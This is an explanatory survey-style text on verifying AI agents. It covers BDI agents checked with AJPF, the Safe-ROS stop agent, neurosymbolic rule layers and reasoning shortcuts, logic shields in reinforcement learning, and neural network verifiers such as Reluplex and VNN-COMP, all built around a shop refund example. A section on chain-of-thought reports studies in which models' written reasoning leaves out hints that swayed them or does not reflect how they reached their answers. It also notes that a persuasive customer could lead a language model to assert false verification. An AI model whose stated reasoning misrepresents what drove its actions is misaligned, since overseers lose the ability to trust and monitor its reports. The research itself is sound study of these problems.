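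"Exactly when" rules out both false alarms and misses. The refund rule only needs to rule out false alarms, in which the identity check accepts someone it should reject. If the check wrongly rejects Ana, that will annoy her, but it cannot cause an unverified refund. The search robot's proof, however, fails if the sensor misses people.

AJPF's properties also concern named individuals. Dennis and colleagues note that "every square" was shorthand for a list of nine squares. Similarly, the refund property above covers only Ana and order 417. An engineer who wants to establish it for all customers needs a separate argument that the program treats them alike.

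### Aircraft, satellites and the cost of checking

Fisher and colleagues, then at Liverpool, applied the method to an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. They restated three of the British "Rules of the Air" in terms of the agent's beliefs and verified them with AJPF. The rule against taxiing without permission became the property that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance. The rule for two aircraft approaching head-on became the property that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes its own direction is to the right. The third rule covered turns near an aerodrome. The clearance property would still hold if the radio software mistook another aircraft's clearance for the agent's own.

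A failed attempt at proof can still be useful. The same group tried to verify that a satellite agent would always get back onto its path under suitable conditions, and the failed attempts exposed several bugs. In one case, if the satellite received a message to move elsewhere while it was dealing with a broken fuel line, it tried to go to two places at once. Dennis and colleagues mention that the satellite code was written before anyone planned to verify it, so these were mistakes competent programmers had made in ordinary work.

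The main practical obstacle is the number of states. In the 2011 tests, AJPF needed between 79 and 294 states to check simple properties of three agents bidding for a single task, but the count grew exponentially with the number of agents. A harder test used two robots that collect and burn rubbish on a 5 × 5 grid. It checked that one robot at some point believes it is checking the grid and intends to continue. Earlier researchers had translated the robots' program into the input language of Spin, a widely used model checker that is much faster than AJPF.

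In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet (2024) also use translation. They extended GOAL into a language called vGOAL and wrote a program for three warehouse robots that carry workpieces between stations. Their tool generates a model from the program, and the model checker NuSMV then tests whether battery levels and positions are always safe and whether the robots can finish their deliveries if no errors occur.

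| Program | Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rubbish robots | AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |
| Two rubbish robots | Translation to Spin | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Three warehouse robots, one delivery each | vGOAL and NuSMV | 1,799 | 90 seconds to build the model, 2 to check it |
| Three warehouse robots, three deliveries each | vGOAL and NuSMV | 45,743 | 7 hours to build the model, 24 minutes to check it |

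AJPF took more than a second per state, because each step of the agent involves a great many low-level Java instructions. Spin processed about 5,000 states a second. But a proof about a translated program applies to the original only if the translation preserves the program's meaning. Yang and Holvoet prove that theirs does. Even so, going from one delivery per robot to three multiplied the number of states by 25 and the time to build the model by nearly 280.

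*A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) also describes AJPF as a bottleneck and translates its agents into models for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Engineers can then estimate how likely a failure is, provided they can supply realistic probabilities for the environment's behaviour. The agent can also query its PRISM model while it runs to predict the consequences of its options.

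Checking the agent also leaves the rest of the system unexamined. For a simulated Curiosity rover, *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) used AJPF on the agent and a program verifier, Dafny, on the agent's interface with the environment. It used a third formalism to model the software that carries out the agent's actions, and derived runtime monitors from all three models. The refund agent would need similar work on the identity tool, the payment tool and the software that produces percepts.

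### Reasons that an inspector can read

Fisher and colleagues defend belief-relative properties as worth proving in their own right. They argue that no model of the real world is ever complete, so we cannot prove that an autonomous system will never cause harm, but we can prove that it never chooses an action it believes will lead to harm. They compare this to how we judge people, whom we usually regard as acting safely if they competently made the safest choice they could see. Safety cases for aircraft tend to assume that the pilot means well, whereas an inspector can examine a BDI agent's equivalent of the pilot's intentions.

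Explicit reasons also help after something has gone wrong or looked odd. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a design for a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store, with a component that records the agent's percepts, beliefs and choice of plan. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the component can report that the rover believed there was an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a point next to a waste drum. The agent would then try out the instruction without moving and report which condition blocks the plan. Similarly, the refund agent could tell Ana that it did not pay because it has no record of a successful check.

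"Never knowingly" is a weak standard for an agent with few beliefs. The refund agent has no predicate for fraud, so it would satisfy "never knowingly pays a fraudster" even if it paid many of them. A designer could even make such a property easier to prove by removing beliefs from the program. Fisher and colleagues recognise that the accuracy and reliability of an agent's beliefs need separate analysis, but they set that task aside. The analysis is harder when a neural network derives the beliefs from camera images or free text, because every guarantee about the real world must then account for the network's errors.

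BDI agents are also limited by their hand-written plans. Agiollo and Omicini report that in most BDI systems programmers write the plans beforehand, and the agent only chooses among them. If Ana wants to keep half her order and take store credit for the rest, the four-plan agent has no plan for her request. Each plan added to handle such requests also enlarges the space that the model checker has to search. Developers built refund agents on language models largely to avoid writing all these plans.

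### Safe-ROS: a small agent that can stop a robot

A BDI agent need not run the whole system. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, gave a Gwendolen agent a single duty on a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear stores. Ordinary navigation software, with no formal guarantee, drives the robot. The agent is a separate safety function, and its requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The whole program is one plan:

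```
+too_close : { True } <- stop_moving, +stopped;
```

A Java component reads the robot's laser scanner and produces the percept too_close when the shortest distance falls below 5 cm. The action stop_moving signals another small program, which sits between the navigation software and the wheels and replaces every speed command with zero.

Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to verify that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. This is weaker than the requirement because AJPF cannot express deadlines, so "immediately" became "eventually". A robot moving at half a metre a second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay could cause it to hit a waste drum. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest real-time checking as future work.

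The other weakness is in the belief "stopped". The plan adds this belief itself, straight after sending the command, much as the refund agent records a refund without waiting for the bank. The property would therefore hold on a robot with no brakes. A belief that came from a wheel sensor would make the result more informative, but proving that the agent eventually acquires it would require an assumption that the wheels obey. (The published excerpt of the verification stub supplies "stopped" at random but never too_close. With only those percepts the property would hold trivially, although for a one-plan program it is easy to see that it holds anyway.)

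The rest of the evidence covers part of this gap. Benjumea and colleagues modelled in Dafny the program that controls the speed commands, and proved that it outputs zero speed whenever a stop is in force and otherwise passes commands through unchanged. The proof covers the Dafny model, but the robot runs a Python version. In a simulated waste store, the agent had to intervene repeatedly, even after the team had adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe routes. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way, and it stopped every time it detected one within the limit. They note that stopping is not always safe, for instance beside a hazard. The agent and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner in this prototype, so a faulty scanner could give both wrong data.

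Safe-ROS largely avoids the problems of scale. Its single plan is easy to write and quick to check, and the navigation software can be arbitrarily complex as long as its commands pass through the gate. A shop could do the same by letting a language model talk to customers while giving only the four-plan agent access to the payment tool.

### BDI agents with language models inside

Agiollo and Omicini count dozens of new frameworks a year that combine machine learning with BDI agents. They criticise the more common practice of building agents on language models without any notion of belief or intention, which they call eliminativism, a term borrowed from Ricci and colleagues. They accept that such agents perform remarkably well, but object on engineering grounds that agents are harder to design systematically without these notions. A property like "whenever the agent pays, it believes the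 customer is verified" is also harder to state if nothing in the system counts as the belief.

What we can still prove about a combined agent depends on where the language model is used in the cycle. If the model only turns messages into percepts, for example by reading "I want my money back for the kettle" as requested(ana, 417), the belief-relative proof still holds, because AJPF has already tried every combination of these percepts. The real-world property also still holds, provided that check_passed(ana) can come only from the identity tool and that the tool is reliable. If the model can also produce that percept, a persuasive message from a customer may cause it to do so.

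In other designs, a model evaluates the guards. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, an agent whose beliefs and plan conditions are in ordinary language. A language-inference model, trained to predict whether one text follows from another, checks whether the beliefs entail a plan's condition. This makes plans more flexible, but checking a guard is no longer a simple lookup. The model might classify "the customer has proved her identity" as following from "the customer gave her order number", so even the belief-relative property depends on a network's output. The survey also warns that calls to a language model may be too slow for agents that must react in real time.

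A plan can also call a language model as one of its steps. *astra-langchain4j* (Collier, Beaumont and Ciortea, 2026) presents a library that does this for ASTRA, a language in the AgentSpeak family. A plan can fill a prompt with the agent's current beliefs, send it to the model and store the answer in a variable. In one demonstration, agents asked gpt-4o-mini or gemini-1.5-flash for moves in tic-tac-toe. They usually lost to a program that takes the first free square, and sometimes the model chose an occupied square. Both models are far behind current ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would play today. The plan used the model's answer directly as the agent's move. A guard that tested whether the square was free would have prevented illegal moves from any model, but it would not have prevented poor legal moves.

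The proof is most at risk when the language model writes new plans during the run, because AJPF has not checked them. Fisher and colleagues left agents that plan and learn to future work, but suggested that an agent might reason about a new plan before using it, to make sure it violates no important property. For the refund agent, a simple version would reject any new plan that contains the action "pay" without verified(C) in its guard. This check is quick and doesn't require trusting the model that wrote the plan.

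## Neurosymbolic systems: logical rules inside a learned model

A neurosymbolic system joins a neural network to symbolic rules or a logical reasoner. For the shop, the network would read whatever a customer types, which the four-plan BDI agent cannot do, and the rules would keep the output within policy. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the rules are connected to the network. Engineers can penalise violations during training, build a final layer that makes violations impossible, or pass the network's output to a separate solver.

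Suppose a network reads a conversation and outputs a probability of 0.3 for "refund" (pay now) and 0.4 for "verified" (the customer has passed the identity check). We treat the two as independent. The rule is refund → verified. It contains no reference to time, so "verified" has to record whether the customer passed the check earlier in the conversation, as the stored bit v did in the one-bit program.

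### A penalty during training

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, added a term for breaking a rule. Up to a constant factor, it is

semantic loss = −ln P(the rule holds)

where P comes from the network's own output probabilities. Engineers multiply this term by a weight of their choice and add it to the ordinary loss.

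In the example, the rule fails only if the agent pays and the customer is unverified, which has probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.82, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. Logically equivalent formulas always get the same loss, which is not true of some earlier penalties based on fuzzy logic.

The penalty needs no labelled examples, and Xu and colleagues first used it to learn from unlabelled data. Their rule for images of handwritten digits was that each image shows exactly one digit. With 100 labelled images, the rule raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%.

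Semantic loss is weaker as a safety measure. Training can reduce the loss by lowering the probability of "refund" or by raising the probability of "verified", but a higher probability of "verified" does not mean that anyone has passed a check. A network that always outputs "verified" has zero semantic loss. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a model satisfies the rules trivially without learning the concepts in them. The penalty also applies only during training, so it does not prevent the finished network from breaking the rule on a new message.

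### A layer that enforces the rule

*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) replaced the network's last layer with one that conditions on the rule. The new layer multiplies the probability of each combination of outputs by 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and by 0 if it doesn't, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

| Refund | Verified | Network alone | Conditioned on the rule |
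|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| yes | no | 0.18 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| no | no | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The probability of a refund falls from 0.3 to 0.12/0.82, or about 0.15. The forbidden combination becomes impossible for every input and any weights, because the layer multiplies its probability by zero. The proof requires trust in the formula and the layer's code, but no inspection of the network.

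But "verified" is still the network's estimate. Conditioning even raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.40/0.82, or about 0.49, although no new check has taken place. If 0.4 was accurate and the agent draws its action from the conditioned probabilities, it pays in about 15% of such conversations, and 60% of those payments go to unverified customers. Nearly 9% of the conversations therefore end in an unverified refund, compared with 18% before conditioning, even though the layer never outputs a refund together with "unverified".

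The remedy is to take the value of "verified" from the identity tool's record instead of from the network. Ahmed and colleagues make this possible by allowing the rule to refer to discrete inputs as well as outputs. If the record contains no successful check, the layer sets the refund probability to zero. If it contains one, the probability stays at 0.3. The layer then does the same job as the one-bit program and, like that program, depends on the record being accurate.

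Ahmed and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks in which an output can be malformed: finding the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with missing edges, predicting how a person would rank four types of sushi given their ranking of six others, and finding the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the game Warcraft II. Below, an output is "consistent" if it is a proper path or ranking, and "correct" if it exactly matches the right answer.

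| Task | Consistent: no rule | Consistent: semantic loss | Consistent: layer | Correct: semantic loss | Correct: layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft route | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

The penalty helped a lot on two tasks and very little on the third. An improved version reached 91.6% and 96.0% on the first two, still without a guarantee. The layer's 100% follows from its design and is not an experimental finding. The layer also produced more correct answers, but on the grid task more than 60% of its well-formed paths were not the shortest.

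### Pipelines that end in a solver

In a pipeline, the network supplies symbols and a separate reasoner draws the conclusion. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests a well-known example, DeepProbLog, which connects neural networks to ProbLog, a relative of Prolog in which facts have probabilities. In a standard exercise, the system sees two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The network assigns probabilities to the digits, and the reasoner calculates the probability of each sum by adding up the probabilities of all the digit pairs that give it. The training labels give only the correct sums, but because the reasoning is differentiable arithmetic, an error in the sum can be used to correct the network that read the digits.

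The reasoner guarantees that its answer follows from the symbols the network gives it. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, the reasoner adds the digits correctly but gets the wrong answer.

Neurosymbolic systems that use a language model usually have it translate a problem into a formal language and then run a solver on the translation. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The translation may not run, which is easy to notice, or it may run but encode a different problem, in which case the solver returns a valid answer to the wrong problem.

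Solvers are also stricter than language models about what follows from a text. In tests on legal contracts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found many cases in which language models judged that a statement followed from a clause, while the solver found that it did not, because the formal version lacked a necessary assumption. The models were more accurate overall, partly because they filled such gaps with assumptions the text did not support. Translation into logic was the main bottleneck. The shop would want this strictness when someone tries to infer "verified" from "the customer gave her order number", but not if it led the solver to refuse a legitimate refund because nobody had written down that a kettle is a product.

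Developers sometimes describe such systems as verified, but the word can mean different things. *Forethought* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic components that check every neural output. It states that "verification" here means checking each component's contract and testing the rest, not proving the whole system correct.

### Symbols that satisfy the rules and mean the wrong things

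A network can satisfy every rule and give the right answers even when its symbols don't mean what their names suggest. Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training data as well as possible but does not recover the intended concepts.

For example, suppose the shop refunds an item without a return if a photograph shows the right product and shows damage. The network outputs two symbols, "right product" and "damaged", and the rule approves the refund if both are true. The training data record only whether staff approved or declined. There are four kinds of photograph. For the kind with the right product and real damage, the network must mark both symbols true, or the system would decline a valid claim. For each of the other three kinds, it can output any of the three combinations that lead to refusal. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign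 the symbols with perfect accuracy, and only one of them is the intended one.

In 23 of the 26 shortcuts, the symbol "damaged" is wrong for at least one kind of photograph. Nobody would notice until the shop used the symbol for something else, such as reporting faulty batches to the manufacturer. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that learns to stop for red lights and pedestrians but classifies pedestrians as red lights. It stops correctly every time, but if engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians.

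Their experiments show that the problem occurs in practice. In one, they trained systems to add two handwritten digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can get the sums right by reading an even pair as an odd pair with the same total, for example 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both misses and false alarms. A network trained with semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

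More data does not always prevent shortcuts. In another experiment, the task was to say whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd, and the training data covered every case. Marconato and colleagues collected 30 near-optimal models for each of three methods, and all of them had learned a shortcut. Forcing the network to derive each symbol from its own part of the input removed the shortcuts in this task, and would also leave only the intended assignment in the photograph example. But the systems in the even-and-odd experiment already had this restriction and still learned shortcuts.

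Training on several tasks that share symbols can work well. When systems had to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, all three methods scored above 98 on the digits. The most direct remedy is to label the symbols, which costs money. On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog's rule layer guaranteed that predictions obeyed the safety rules, but without concept labels the system scored 71.4 on the actions and only 39.4 on the 21 concepts behind them. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2.

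Switching to another neurosymbolic design does not remove the cause. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that shortcuts can arise whenever the rules allow the right answer to follow from the wrong symbols. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules and treats the search for them as a constraint problem. Designers can then check before deployment whether the rules allow a second assignment of meanings. If they do, someone has to add rules, tasks or labels. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, concludes that finding effective remedies without substantial labelling costs is still an open problem.

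### Rule layers inside a policy

The same kind of layer can sit inside a policy that chooses actions over time. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, and it may do dangerous things along the way. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, put a ProbLog program on top of the policy. The program contains the policy's action probabilities, uncertain facts from sensors, and rules about safety. It computes how likely each action is to be safe and adjusts the policy:

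new probability of action = old probability × P(safe if the agent takes this action) / P(safe overall)

In their example, a car accelerates with probability 0.5, and its sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle in front. Under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The policy brakes, does nothing or turns left with probability 0.1 each, and turns right with probability 0.2. The chance of an obstacle is 20% on the left and 50% on the right. To complete the calculation, suppose that turning into an obstacle always causes a crash and that braking and doing nothing are always safe. The original policy is then safe with probability 0.52, and the shield reduces the probability of accelerating to 0.5 × 0.28/0.52, or about 0.27.

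The adjusted policy is safe with probability 0.68, which is an improvement, but the car still does something unsafe about a third of the time in this situation. Yang and colleagues prove that the shield never makes a policy less safe by the program's estimate, which is a much weaker guarantee than preventing accidents. If the facts and rules are all certain, each action is either safe or unsafe, and the formula removes the unsafe ones as long as the policy gives at least one safe action a nonzero probability.

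Yang and colleagues tested the method in two simple games and a car-racing simulation. Combining the shield with a semantic loss for unsafe policies was safer than using either alone. With noisy sensors, the combination caused 51.3% fewer violations during training than PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no safety mechanism, and 24.5% fewer than a shield that rounded the sensor readings to yes or no and rejected actions based on them. In the racing simulation, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors did not capture the car's inertia, so a move that looked safe could still carry the car onto the grass.

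A shield that looks further ahead can reduce violations but needs much more computation. In one game, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced the normalised violation count from 0.82 to 0.57. At four steps, the compiled program grew from 116 to 373,676 units, and each evaluation took 27 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this cost by judging whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next crossing. A second network learns from experience how likely each manoeuvre is to finish safely, and the shield adjusts the choice of manoeuvre by the same formula as before. On a map where the vehicle sometimes repeated its previous action against its will, this caused 98% fewer violations than the step-by-step shield if they trained the second network beforehand, and 75% fewer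 if it learned alongside the policy. They assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. The long-range estimate now comes from a trained network, so the evidence for it is experimental. (Shields that designers compute from a model of the environment, by solving a game against it, can cover an unlimited future.)

### Written reasoning and logical derivations

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The refund agent might write that the customer has passed the check, that the order is hers, and that it will therefore pay. Like a derivation, this is a sequence of statements in which a reader can check individual steps, and earlier statements can influence later ones because the model takes them as input. But no fixed set of rules determines which statement may come next, and nothing forces the final action to follow from the text.

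*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes valid written reasoning, whose steps are correct and fit together, from faithful written reasoning, which reflects what the model relied on. A formal proof needs only to be valid, because a correct proof establishes its theorem however its author came up with it. If the refund agent had to submit a formal derivation of "this refund is permitted" from the tool's records, and a checker rejected every invalid derivation, the shop would not need to know how the model produced the one it submitted. Faithfulness matters when people read the reasoning to find out why the model did something or what it will do next.

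Ordinary prose is hard to check for validity, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. Small models were trained only on valid solutions. On problems like those in training, their correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these faulty solutions had correct grammar and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

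They also trained models on solutions that belonged to unrelated problems. These models still answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly, mostly the short ones, but never wrote a valid solution. On problems longer than those in training, they did about as well as always answering zero. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports similar behaviour in models that plan routes through mazes. Those trained on mismatched traces wrote traces for a different maze. *Position* (2025), which objects to calling such text "thinking", reports that further training with rewards for correct answers improved accuracy while the traces remained almost entirely invalid. These experiments show that a correct answer is poor evidence that the written reasoning is valid. However, the models were specially trained, and invalid text does not prove that the network did no useful reasoning internally.

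A common test of faithfulness adds a misleading hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its text mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from 12 open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases.

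*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right, since an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others accurately. But an omission can matter a great deal. If the agent decided to pay because a customer claimed to be the shop's owner, the shop needs to see that in the log.

Flawless written reasoning does not show that a model used it to reach its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts a model whose answer depends on the step it has just written with one that computes the answer directly from the question and ignores the step. Both can write the same text, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this by removing one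 sentence at a time, and classed the reasoning of most of the frontier models it tested as "decorative". Gemini 2.5 Pro was one exception, with 54% of its sentences necessary on school mathematics. The test may be too harsh, because a careful argument often still holds without one of its sentences.

Faithfulness also varies between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning ones, although it used only one kind of hint. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests for its newest systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI use different methods in the evaluations they report. The shop can reasonably search the agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it should not accept the sentence "the customer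 has passed the check" in place of the tool's record.

### Verifying the network and the rules together

A rule layer consists of ordinary arithmetic, so a verification tool can treat it as part of the network. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check whether small changes to an input could alter the system's conclusion. The method compiles the rule into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, attaches it to the network's outputs, and exports the result in a format that existing network verifiers accept.

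For the refund rule, the circuit computes 1 − r(1 − v), where r and v are the probabilities of "refund" and "verified". Suppose small changes to the input can move r anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4 and v between 0.3 and 0.5. The worst case is r = 0.4 and v = 0.3, where the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. The extremes always occur where each probability is at one end of its range, but a rule with n symbols has 2ⁿ such combinations. Manginas and colleagues show that computing exact bounds is intractable in general, so they compute a range that is guaranteed to contain the true one but may be too wide. The method can therefore fail to certify a robust system, though any system it does certify is robust.

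They applied it to a driving system with two networks, one that detects red lights and cars ahead and one that chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule required the vehicle to brake if there was a red light or a car in front. They counted the system as robust at a given image if the rule held with probability above 0.5 for every slightly altered version of that image. This is far from proof that the car brakes at red lights, because it covers only slight alterations of particular images, and "red light" means whatever the detector outputs. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the two outputs satisfy the rule, and the verifier may certify the system as robust at that image.

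*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) describes end-to-end verification as computationally intractable for robots and similar systems, and recommends proving properties of components separately. Each proof shows what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions, and engineers then check that the other components meet those assumptions. The proof about the one-bit refund program is already of this kind, because it relies on an assumption about the identity check and needs no proof about the language model.

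## Proofs about a network before it is deployed

After training, a network's weights are fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. We can therefore state theorems about the network, usually of the form "for every input in the set X, the output is in the set Y". A network verifier is a program that tries to prove such a theorem or find a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is not in Y.

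Suppose the shop trains a tiny network to pick out damage claims that it should refund at once, without asking for the item back. The input x₁ is how damaged the item looks in the customer's photograph, and x₂ is its price, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes

h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y = h − 1.5

and the system pays at once if y is positive. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", replaces a negative number with 0 and leaves any other number unchanged.

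### Following ranges through the network

The manager wants to be sure that cheap items with moderate damage never get an instant refund. Say that moderate damage means x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6, and cheap means x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. No one can test all of these inputs, because there are infinitely many, but we can follow the whole range through the network:

1. 2x₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. 2x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and at most 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
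3. These values are all positive, so ReLU leaves them alone, and h is between 0.5 and 1.1.
4. y is between −1 and −0.4.

So y is always negative, and the system never pays immediately for such an item. This method is called interval bound propagation, and it takes little more computation than running the network a few times.

The interval method can raise false alarms. Take a network with two identical units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x), and the output y = a − b, which is always 0. If x ranges over [0, 1], then so do a and b, and the interval method gives y the range [−1, 1]. It doesn't track that a and b depend on the same x, so it allows for a being 1 while b is 0. It therefore can't prove that y stays below 0.5, even though this is true. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, and in a deep network the excess tends to grow, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

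Better methods store two linear expressions for each unit instead of two numbers. In the example, x is never negative, so a and b both equal x, and the difference x − x cancels to 0. The case where x can have either sign is harder. If x is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 and never below the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. This gives

a − b ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 1, which is no better than the interval method. With α = ½ it is exactly ½. The leading verifiers search for good slopes automatically and run the calculation on graphics processors.

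### Exact answers and what they cost

The bound of ½ is still not the true answer, 0. We can close the gap by splitting the problem at x = 0. If x is at least 0, both units equal x, and if x is at most 0, both units are 0. The difference is 0 in either case.

Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes bounds, and if they are too loose to show whether the property holds, it picks a unit whose input could have either sign and splits the problem into two, one for each sign. It closes a branch when the bounds prove the property there, and it stops the search if it finds a counterexample. The method is complete for ReLU networks because once every sign is fixed, the network is linear and standard algorithms give an exact answer. But 30 undecided units could produce more than a billion branches.

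Reluplex, published by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, was an early complete method. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It starts with values that satisfy the network's linear equations but may break the ReLU rule at some units. It then repairs those units one at a time, and splits the problem in two only when the same unit keeps breaking the rule.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof shows that a network can encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, that clause becomes

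1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

which is 0 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and 1 for any other combination. More units check that every input really is 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and for thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. In 2026, the annual contest for network verifiers included 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

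### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had trained 45 networks to replace a large table of advice. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and 300 ReLU units in six layers. It scores five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "turn left", and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One of the ten properties they checked is that the advice is not "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

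The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition still uses these networks, now with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 proofs.

### The 2026 competition

The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Claude Code write the program.

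| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
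| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems let only one pixel vary. The transformers, which belong to the same family of designs as language models, are tiny but had the lowest share of solved problems. Their makers had kept them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and allowed each pixel value to change by only 1/255 of its range. On the traffic-sign networks, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties.

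These shares don't tell us how often a verifier would succeed on a practical problem, because some benchmark designers had removed the easy cases and the entrants voted on which benchmarks counted towards the main track. α,β-CROWN was tested more systematically on six image classifiers that their makers had trained to be easy to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per problem, it left 5% of 60,000 problems undecided. But such training makes the networks less accurate. One of the six, which had to withstand changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel value, correctly classified 57% of unaltered test images. The verifier could prove that it stayed correct under every permitted change for only 35% of the test images.

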